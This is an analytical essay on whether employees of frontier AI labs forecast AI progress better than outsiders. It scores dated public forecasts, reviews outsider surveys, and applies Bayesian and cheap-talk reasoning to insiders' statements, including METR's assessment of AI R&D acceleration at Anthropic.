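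Buck and Anders measured a technical employee's inside knowledge as a share of the chief executive's. This assumes that the chief executive knows the most, which is probably right for launch plans and large chip orders. But an engineer who never speaks in public may know the most about whether a new training method works. When an executive and an engineer at the same lab disagree about something the engineer works on, outsiders shouldn't automatically believe the executive.

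### Prediction markets inside companies

Some companies have tried to collect this scattered knowledge by letting employees bet on internal questions. Ford, Best Buy and Hewlett-Packard have used such markets to forecast things like product demand and whether projects will finish on time, according to Huang and colleagues. Employees can usually trade anonymously, so they don't have to tell their manager directly that a project is late.

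The main study is Cowgill and Zitzewitz's *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), which examined markets at Google, Ford and a large materials company. At Google, employees traded with play money that gave them chances to win prizes. At all three companies, the markets improved on the forecasts of in-house experts, reducing mean squared error by as much as 25%. A 25% reduction in squared error is about a 13% reduction in ordinary units, so a typical error of 1,000 cars would fall to about 870.

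Both sides in that comparison were insiders, so the result doesn't show how much of an advantage employees would have over outsiders. It does suggest that many employees together can know more than the person whose job is to make the forecast.

Google's market also had an optimism bias, with prices too high for outcomes that would be good for the company. Cowgill and Zitzewitz, in earlier work with Justin Wolfers, traced part of the bias to newly hired employees, while longer-serving staff and more experienced traders were better calibrated. The bias shrank over time. Experienced and previously successful traders bet against it, and less skilled traders tended to leave, so the improvement may have come partly from learning and partly from a change in who was trading.

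New hires' optimism makes it harder to use them to measure the value of access. A person who becomes more confident about Anthropic's models soon after joining may have seen impressive results or may have been influenced by the enthusiasm of a new workplace. Comparing new hires with people who are about to join, as in the proposed study, would not separate these explanations, because only the new hires would have been exposed to the results and the enthusiasm. Scoring the forecasts would help, since enthusiasm alone should not make them more accurate.

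A lab could run an internal market on launch dates, benchmark scores or safety incidents. It would have to keep the prices secret, because an outsider who saw them could bet on the same events in public markets. Some traders could also influence the outcomes they bet on, as in public markets. Separate markets for different teams might protect confidential research, but each would draw on fewer people's knowledge.

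Such a market would be most useful for questions that settle often. Ford's staff could learn from repeated sales figures, and Google's traders could see within months which of their bets had failed. Employees betting on whether AI will do most AI research by 2036 would get no comparable feedback for years, so any optimism among them might not fade as it did at Google.

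## The record of lab insiders' forecasts about AI

Outsiders can't see how lab employees would bet among themselves, so they have to judge insiders by their public statements. A public forecast is evidence of accuracy only if it has a date, a speaker who had inside access at the time, and an outcome that outsiders can check. Few forecasts meet all three conditions. For example, *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that collects and scores forecasts, includes Mark Zuckerberg's 2025 guess that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's internal work on coding agents. Outsiders can't check this forecast because only Meta can measure how much of that code AI writes.

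The forecasts that qualify are a biased sample, because executives choose which expectations to announce, and those who expect little to happen next year have little reason to say so. Most of the forecasts about 2025 that the series scored overestimated AI, but the series warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive.

Journalists pass on the boldest claims, often loosely. In January 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* counted three failed forecasts by industry leaders. It attributed to Sam Altman the forecast that "fully autonomous AIs" would enter the workforce in 2025, but he had made the weaker claim that the first AI agents might do so. It also attributed to Dario Amodei the forecast that AI would write 90% of all software code by the end of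 2025, but he had set an earlier deadline of three to six months from March.

A complete record would avoid some of these problems. The State of AI Report, an annual review written outside the labs, publishes about ten predictions for the coming year and grades all of them in the next edition. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. No frontier lab appears to publish anything similar, so nobody knows how many forecasts, good or bad, insiders have made but never announced.

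### Eight forecasts

The table lists eight forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 whose deadlines have passed. The three by Amodei come from a public interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI, 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
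| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | 3 to 6 months | False |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | 12 months | Did not happen |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | Anthropic's models "may actually hit" safety level ASL-3 | End of 2025 | Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025 |
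| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic, September 2025 | Models will work alone for "full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | True, at a 50% success rate |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, in OpenAI's own judgment |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI "capable of making very small discoveries" | 2026 | Far too cautious |

None of these forecasts came with a probability, so nobody can give them Brier scores without guessing what the speaker meant by "may" or "probably". Eight forecasts are also too few for a meaningful average. The deadlines are all less than two years after the forecasts, so the table provides no evidence about insiders' accuracy at ten years.

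Musk's forecast is the least informative about whether inside access improves forecasts. It concerned AI in general and had no agreed test, and he made a similar one a year later, saying that digital superintelligence might arrive in 2025 and, if not, would arrive in 2026 "for sure".

### Ninety percent of the code

As an insider, Amodei should have been well placed to make his forecast about code. Its horizon was short, and he could have asked his staff how much of Anthropic's code its model Claude was already writing and how fast that share was growing.

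Seven months later, Ryan Greenblatt scored Amodei's forecast in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He charitably assumed that Amodei had meant only Anthropic, since the forecast looks much worse for the whole software industry. He counted only merged code, meaning code added to a shared code base, and put Claude's share at about 50%, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting single-use scripts would bring the share closer to 90%, but few people would have understood the forecast to include them.

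Greenblatt took Amodei's "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half months, and so perhaps a 65% chance of success within six months. A 65% forecast of something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.42, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Greenblatt had expected Amodei's forecast to fail, and guesses that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning he would have given slightly more than twice as much probability to what happened. His estimates draw partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so he isn't a pure outsider.

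Insiders also disagreed about how much of Anthropic's code Claude was writing at the time. In September 2025 Amodei said it was "70, 80, 90%". In a later interview he called the 90% forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly. An Anthropic employee told a conference that the company-wide figure was 90%, which Greenblatt considers plainly false. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, told NPR in October that the tool wrote most of the company's code, but he wouldn't give a percentage. Insiders can evidently be wrong about their company's present as well as its future, perhaps because they generalise from the teams they know best.

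Amodei's forecast was more accurate about the direction of change than about its date. By January 2026, Cherny had not written any code himself for more than two months, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026). The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* reports that in May, 14 months after the forecast, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic would probably have said so if the share had passed 90%. Amodei's deadline was therefore too early by at least several months and probably by eight or more, but someone who had expected the change to take five years would have been further off.

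Six months after the forecast, The Information asked Claude to grade it for the industry as a whole. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI had written 20% to 25% of the code reaching production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the true share would have to be almost four times as high for the forecast to be correct.

### Forecasts that came true

In the same interview Amodei said that Anthropic's models might reach ASL-3 that year. ASL-3 is the level in the company's safety policy for models that could, for example, let an unskilled person do work towards a biological weapon that would otherwise require a doctorate in virology. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

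This forecast was easier than the one about code. Anthropic had already said that its previous model was getting close, it presumably had early results from the next one, and it made the final decision itself. Amodei therefore had private information and some control over the outcome, and he was right. His forecast about code, which was wrong, concerned how quickly AI would take over thousands of daily tasks.

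Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made his forecast by extending a public trend from METR, a research group that measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. An outsider could have made the same prediction from the same chart, so its success is evidence of good judgment rather than of access to private information. Counting a 50% success rate as being able to work for a full day is also generous.

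On 28 October 2025, OpenAI set its target of building an AI research intern, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The Information called it a "very specific prediction" by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, though it gave a specific date but left "intern" vague. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had met the target and defined an intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition leaves out the hundreds of thousands of AI chips mentioned in the original target.

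Like a launch date, the forecast was also a plan, because OpenAI chose the goal and directed its own staff towards it. The company also judged the result. The forecast still deserves some credit, because OpenAI had publicly said it might fail completely, and it would have found success hard to claim if it had made little progress.

### Too cautious, and taken by surprise

OpenAI was much too cautious about scientific discovery. In late 2025 it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. By May 2026 one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture, and in September the company reported a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. If that proof holds up, OpenAI underestimated its models by more than a year. Its private information was of limited help because the model that produced the proof only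 began training in August 2026. The company may also have published a deliberately safe forecast while privately expecting more.

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, within a year or a year and a half. OpenAI announced its solution to the problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, about 20 months after his remark. Hassabis had good reason to think the problem would soon be solved, probably from his own team's unpublished results, but he couldn't have known from them that a competitor with a different method would solve it first.

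Other surprises to insiders, such as the popularity of ChatGPT and the strength of DeepSeek-V3, have no dated forecast to score. Amodei, however, said in the March 2025 interview that DeepSeek was nothing unusual, because the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year and DeepSeek's model fit that trend. He was worried that a Chinese company had matched the American labs' engineering for the first time. The distinction is plausible, since labs know their own cost curves well and have little private information about companies in China. But he drew it after the event, so it doesn't show that anyone predicted DeepSeek's result.

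Amodei gave a similar account of his longer record in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the technology had advanced over three years about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. An error of a year or two is nearly as long as the forecast itself for a lab leader who expects the decisive systems in two or three years, though it would be small for a forecast about 2040.

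The best candidate for a successful long-range forecast by insiders is one that Amodei recalled making with several colleagues at OpenAI around 2019, when models could barely write a coherent paragraph. They predicted that within five years AI models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. They had measured how performance improved in models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and they expected the trend to continue at $100 million and beyond. These measurements told them about the rate of progress, which is the kind of private information that should stay useful longest.

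Several of the group wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which supports part of this story. They also founded Anthropic based on it, which suggests they believed the forecast at the time. But researchers whose early experiments led them to wrong forecasts did not end up running leading AI companies, and nobody interviews them about what they expected in 2019.

### People who gained or lost access

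Daniel Kokotajlo published long forecasts before and after working at a lab. In August 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario. He joined OpenAI in 2022, left in 2024, and a year later published *AI 2027* with four co-authors.

The 2021 scenario, published more than a year before ChatGPT, anticipated popular chatbots, models that reason step by step, American restrictions on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. *AI 2027* has been somewhat less accurate so far. According to later grading, actual progress has been roughly 65% to 75% as fast as in the scenario. In the scenario, the first AI able to replace the best programmers arrives 23 months after publication. At the observed pace, it would arrive after 31 to 35 months.

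Two forecasts by one person can't show whether access helped or hurt, and Kokotajlo's two scenarios are hard to compare. The first, written before he had access, looks more accurate. But readers have judged it mostly on whether events of a certain kind happened, and the second on how fast certain numbers rose, which is a stricter test. The first is also famous because it turned out well, while many other scenarios from 2021 have been forgotten. Kokotajlo had been away from OpenAI for a year when the second came out, and he wrote it with people who had never worked there.

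Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also left OpenAI in 2024, wrote that year in his essay *Situational Awareness* that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work) by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* marks him down for another claim in the essay, about how much of the labs' technology would stay proprietary. The grader concedes that the claim holds if it refers only to the very best models. He chose the broader reading because the essay's policy advice depends on it, but an equally fair grader could have chosen the narrower one and reached the opposite verdict.

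Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner were two of several well-known people who left OpenAI in 2024. The others in the table gave their views in 2025.

| Former role at OpenAI | Expectation |
|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, safety researcher | AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" (written in 2024) |
| Miles Brundage, policy adviser | Something clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027, "very roughly" |
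| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | Strong AGI in 5 to 10 years |
| Andrej Karpathy, researcher and co-founder | About a decade |
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | 5 to 20 years until AI can learn as well as a human |

The forecasters were describing somewhat different milestones, and their access at OpenAI differed too. Still, if private information from inside OpenAI in 2023 and early 2024 had been enough to determine when AGI would arrive, their answers should have been closer together. The two most senior technical people, who probably knew the most about the models, expected AGI to take the longest. Five people are far too few to support a strong conclusion, but this is the opposite of what one would expect if greater access led people to shorter timelines.

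### Outsiders' forecasts

Outsiders have a better-documented record on benchmarks. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered AI Digest's survey about the end of 2025. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Epoch AI gives these results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
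| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath question is also an accidental version of the briefing test. On 20 December, three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 24%, up from the previous record of 2%. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30 percentage points below the eventual result, or roughly 11%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) points out that o3 had already beaten the outsiders' forecast for a year later. Anyone at OpenAI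 who had seen the score in early December knew that the typical answer was far too low.

After the announcement, the median rose to about 10 points above the eventual result. One number from inside OpenAI thus cut outsiders' error on a year-ahead question by about two-thirds. Knowing the current level made such a large difference because o3 had jumped so far ahead of everything public. The comparison is rough because different people answered before and after the announcement. The new number also misled some forecasters. Epoch AI later measured o3 at only about 19%, and one of its researchers thinks he put too much weight on the jump.

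Access would have helped less with revenue. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so knowing it would have closed about a fifth of the $14.4 billion gap. The rest arose because revenue grew to 4.8 times its starting level in a year. Insiders could underestimate growth too, as Anthropic did when it planned its computing capacity for 2026.

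Half of the survey's respondents expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected this later, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). This small comparison suggests that an insider's accuracy about next year's scores may be weak evidence of whether their date for AGI is right.

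In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. Steinhardt and users of the forecasting site Metaculus then published their own forecasts for June 2023, and both did well. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast distribution, and the result on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell at the 66th. Metaculus users did slightly better, without access to GPT-4, which set the MMLU record.

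More recent panels have again underestimated progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked for forecasts of the best 2026 score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and the institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the two scores differ by only three problems. Together, the earlier models had already solved three. The institute's case also has other support, since its experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test.

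Outside panels' benchmark forecasts have often been too low, while the best-known forecasts by insiders have mostly been too high. The panels forecast scores on predefined tests, whereas the executives talked about jobs, code and intelligence in general, so these errors don't imply that the truth usually lies between the two groups' forecasts. On questions that combine the two, such as revenue, even unusually optimistic outsiders' forecasts were too low.

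### No comparison by employer

These surveys could show whether lab staff forecast better than other experts, but none appears to have published accuracy scores for frontier lab employees as a group. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes "industry leaders" alongside academic scientists, economists and policy researchers, but many people in the AI industry have never worked at a frontier lab. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) has appendices on panel selection and the results of each question. AI Digest compared its respondents by experience and by how dangerous they think AI is, and Epoch AI's scores don't separate them by employer.

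To compare insiders and outsiders fairly, a survey would have to ask about employment and also record which questions each person skipped and why. One participant in two of the 2022 forecasting contests skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. In the discussion of Steinhardt's results, another commenter argued that someone told a secret in confidence is obliged not to trade on it. Insiders who take this view will skip the questions they know most about, so a survey of their remaining answers would underestimate the value of access.

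### Why insiders expect AGI sooner

Lab leaders give earlier dates for AGI than most other experts. In 2025 Altman expected it during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave it a 50% chance within three years. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. In February 2026 Metaculus users gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033.

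Insiders might be right because they have seen something others haven't. That explanation works well for a case like o3, when OpenAI staff had good reason to expect more from the coming year than outsiders did. It works less well for AGI dates, because people who had worked at the same lab gave dates many years apart, and some insiders rejected the whole approach. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, even as Meta's chief executive was spending billions of dollars on them. LeCun led long-term research and wasn't in charge of Meta's largest models, so he may have seen less than his title suggests. But he kept the same opinion after he left, as one would expect if it came from his theory of intelligence rather than from Meta's test results.

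Selection can make lab researchers much more likely than the field as a whole to expect AGI soon, even if they have no private information. Suppose that 20% of AI researchers expect AGI within ten years, and that they are four times as likely as their colleagues to take a job at a frontier lab. They would then make up half of the labs' researchers (0.2 × 4 = 0.8, against 0.8 × 1 for everyone else), so lab researchers would be two and a half times as likely as the field to expect AGI within ten years.

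These figures are invented, but this kind of selection clearly happens. Anthropic's founders believed in scaling before they started the company, and Kokotajlo was writing about very rapid progress before he joined OpenAI. People who doubt that AGI is near also have less reason to stay at a company organised around building it. Agreement among lab staff is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen at random, but selection doesn't make the believers wrong. The researchers who bet on scaling in 2019 also selected themselves into the labs, and on the whole they were right.

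Incentives may further shorten insiders' timelines, because optimism helps a lab raise money. They can't be the whole explanation, since several people who left labs still expected AGI soon. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his OpenAI shares rather than promise not to criticise the company, and he later published a scenario in which AGI arrived within about two years. His case fits selection and private information equally well, because he held similar views before OpenAI gave him access to anything. For forecasts of events several years away, selection is probably the largest of the three influences, but nobody has surveyed enough people both before and after they joined a lab to measure it.

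## When an insider's unverifiable statement is evidence

Most of what insiders say about unreleased work can't be scored, but outsiders still have to decide how far to believe it. A statement is evidence for a claim only if the speaker would be more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*, and Bayes' rule multiplies it by the earlier odds to give the new ones:

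$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid S)}{P(\text{false}\mid S)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(S\mid \text{true})}{P(S\mid \text{false})}$$

Here *S* is the statement, or any other act that outsiders can observe.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has made a breakthrough, or odds of 1 to 4. An employee then hints at one online. If employees like this one would hint 60% of the time after a breakthrough and 30% of the time without one, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the odds rise to 1 to 2, or 33%. Now suppose the outsider instead sees an act that requires a sacrifice, which happens 30% of the time after a breakthrough and 3% of the time without one. The likelihood ratio is 10, and the odds rise to 10 to 4, or 71%. The sacrifice is less common than the hint after a breakthrough, but it is much stronger evidence because it so rarely happens without one.

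The absence of a hint is also evidence. With the same numbers, the probability should fall from 20% to 12.5% if the employee posts nothing. Few people make this adjustment, because a missing post is easy to overlook. An outsider who reacts only to hints will grow too confident over time.

People also tend to consider whether a hint fits a breakthrough but forget to consider how often such hints appear without one. An employee who posts excitedly before every minor release might hint 90% of the time when there is a breakthrough and 80% of the time when there isn't. A hint from that employee should raise a 20% probability of a breakthrough to only 22%.

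### Talk that costs nothing

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a listener can learn from them. In its model, a sender knows a number that the receiver doesn't, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses an action that affects both of them. They want somewhat different actions, and both know how different.

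Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender will in effect reveal only which of several ranges contains the number. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof and repaired it. The theorem itself is correct.)

In their standard example, applied to a lab, the number is the lab's rate of progress on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Outsiders want an accurate estimate, while an executive wants their estimate to be *b* points too high. There can be at most *N* ranges, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 100.

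| Bias (*b*) | Most ranges possible | The ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 | from 2 to 26 points wide |
| 5 points | 3 | 0–13, 13–47, 47–100 |
| 10 points | 2 | 0–30, 30–100 |
| 25 points or more | 1 | 0–100, so the message is worthless |

An executive with a bias of 10 points wants outsiders to believe a figure 10 points above the true one. If outsiders believed exact figures, an executive whose true figure was 40 would say 50. Outsiders would learn to subtract 10, executives would add more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. Two vague messages can still be informative. Outsiders who hear "slow" estimate 15, the middle of the range from 0 to 30, and those who hear "fast" estimate 65, the middle of the range from 30 to 100. An executive at exactly 30 would like them to believe 40, which is equally far from both estimates. Executives below 30 therefore prefer to say "slow" and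 those above 30 prefer "fast", so both messages are honest.

The ranges widen towards the top because the executive wants to seem fast. An admission of slow progress therefore gives outsiders more information than a boast does. This fits Koo and Yeung's finding that managers' bad news about long-term growth was more informative than their good news.

In the model, outsiders know the size and direction of the speaker's bias, but with labs they often don't. The model also covers only one conversation, while a speaker who wants people to keep listening has a reason to be careful. Even people whose interests nearly match can fail to communicate, because it is always a possible outcome in the model that the receiver ignores everything and the sender has no reason to say anything meaningful.

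### Proof and silence

Talk works very differently when speakers can prove what they say. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each modeled this case in 1981. People in their models can withhold information but cannot lie, as Kartik explains in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. The argument also assumes that the speaker knows the facts, the audience knows that the speaker knows them, proof costs nothing, and the speaker always wants to make the best possible impression.

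Suppose a lab has a benchmark score between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and can publish proof of it. If the audience assumed that a silent lab had an average score of 50, every lab above 50 would publish. The audience would then realise that silent labs were below 50 and estimate their scores at 25, so labs between 25 and 50 would publish too. This continues until every lab with a score above 0 has a reason to publish, and the audience assumes that a silent lab scored 0.

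In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye explained why companies still keep quiet so often. He assumed that a company may have no information and can't prove that it has none. A silent lab could then be hiding a bad score or could simply not have run the test. Let *p* be the probability that it has run the test. A lab publishes only if its score is above a cut-off *x*, which equals the score that the audience infers from silence:

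$$x = \frac{50(1-p) + p\,\frac{x}{100}\cdot\frac{x}{2}}{(1-p) + p\,\frac{x}{100}}$$

The numerator combines labs that have no score, which the audience puts at 50, with labs that are hiding a score below *x*. If *p*, the audience's probability that the lab has run the test, is 50%, the cut-off is about 41, so silence lowers the audience's estimate only from 50 to about 41. If *p* is 90%, the cut-off is 24, and silence lowers the estimate to 24.

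Confidentiality agreements undermine Grossman and Milgrom's argument more thoroughly. Employees who have signed one can't show their evidence, good or bad, so they stay silent either way and their silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Dye's difficulty also applies, because outsiders usually don't know whether a particular employee has seen the result.

A company can publish what its employees can't, so its silence is more informative than theirs, especially about figures that every lab must have. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretraining (a measure derived from loss) has improved over time, and asked other labs to do the same. Rivals can't plausibly claim to have no such figures. One that stays silent may be hiding a poor trend, but it may also have a very good one that it doesn't want competitors to know about. Grossman and Milgrom assumed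 that a company loses nothing by proving its claims, but a lab does lose something when it gives competitors useful information.

Insiders who can't offer proof can still hint on social media. Their hints are vague partly because they have signed confidentiality agreements and partly because a vague hint can't turn out to be wrong. An employee who hints at something big next month gets attention whether or not anything appears, and risks little if nothing does. To use the hint, an outsider would have to know how often that person's hints have come to nothing, and whether they work in a part of the company where they would have seen the result.

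### What speakers gain

Estimating how often someone would make a statement if it were false mostly means considering their motives. These differ by speaker, and some lead to understatement.

| Motive | Who feels it most | Likely effect on what they say |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraising | Executives and employees with shares | More talk of rapid progress and huge markets |
| Recruitment | Research leaders | More talk of exciting work inside the lab |
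| Regulation | Executives and policy staff | Less talk of danger if they fear strict rules, more if they want rules that suit them |
| Rivalry | Executives and researchers | Boasts about results, silence about methods |
| Fear of liability | Lawyers and executives | Fewer claims that someone could later prove false, more formal warnings about known risks |
| Sincere alarm | Safety researchers and some executives | Warnings, even when these hurt the company |

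Suppose an executive who is raising money would claim rapid progress 90% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. If the same executive would say that progress has slowed 10% of the time if progress were rapid and 30% of the time if it weren't, that statement has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of progress not being rapid. A departed safety researcher has nearly the opposite motives, so it would be more surprising for them to say that the danger is small than that it is large.

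### "Drastically faster"

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that labs should slow down. One of his two main reasons was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mostly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI (Amodei, 2026). Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. In the model's system card, the company reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in the card a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

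The two statements can both be true. Most people would call progress at 1.7 times the old rate drastically faster, though it is less than a doubling. The card's statement also covered only the part of the speed-up due to AI and whether it had lasted, while Amodei was describing the whole industry. "Drastically" fits anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, much like the wide upper range in Crawford and Sobel's model.

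Outsiders later got an unusual chance to check. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, who held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR found that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is consistent with both Amodei's statement and the system card.

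The 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates. Those using its most capable internal model put their productivity, on average, at about 12 times what it would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A worker could be much more productive without the lab progressing much faster, because research can depend on slow experiments however quickly people write code. Employees may also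 misjudge their own speed. METR (2026) had concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

METR's visit also resembles the briefing test, since it gave skilled outsiders much of what insiders know. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After eleven weeks, METR's estimate was close to Anthropic's. This suggests that private information, more than temperament or salary, explains why Anthropic's staff thought progress had sped up. But this is only one case, and METR relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers to collect and analyse the data. It also does not show that the insiders' longer-range forecasts are right.

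Unreleased models were an important part of what METR saw. The newer internal models' scores made it untenable to argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. thezvi thinks someone looking only at public models could reasonably have argued this. METR therefore had private information about the rate of progress as well as its current level.

### The redacted evidence

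Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the removed material (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)).

METR had read the hidden evidence and based its conclusions partly on it, so Anthropic can't have been hiding evidence that clearly contradicted those conclusions. This weakens the suspicion, which follows from Grossman and Milgrom's result, that the hidden evidence was unfavourable. Anthropic also had other reasons to hide it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially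 sensitive information and give other developers a road map.

thezvi takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. Perhaps it is, but METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

An invented example shows how much evidence METR's check added. Suppose an outsider in August gave a 40% chance that AI had made Anthropic's progress at least 1.5 times as fast. If Amodei was 60% likely to write his essay with such a speed-up and 30% likely without one, the essay should have raised the outsider's estimate to 57%. If METR was 60% likely to reach its conclusion with the speed-up and 10% likely without it, its report should then have raised the estimate to 89%. That final figure is slightly too high, because METR worked with data from Anthropic, whose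 claim it was checking.

thezvi argues that outsiders should not have needed the report. People with access had been warning loudly for months that their private information pointed to short timelines, so anyone could have inferred roughly what that information looked like. The argument is fairly good for a claim about the present pace, which employees can observe directly. It is weaker for their views on what happens next, because labs attract people who already expected rapid progress and would probably have been worried anyway.

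### A joint paper and a sceptic

In September more than 20 researchers, including lab scientists and academics, published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. They tentatively extrapolated that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. The academics' signatures add some evidence because most of these academics don't gain when a lab's valuation rises. The signatures add less than agreement from a random sample of academics would, since people who doubt the idea are unlikely to sign such a paper.

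The futurist Ramez Naam read the available data more sceptically. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. A lab can therefore double its pace without starting a runaway process. He adds that he could be wrong, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

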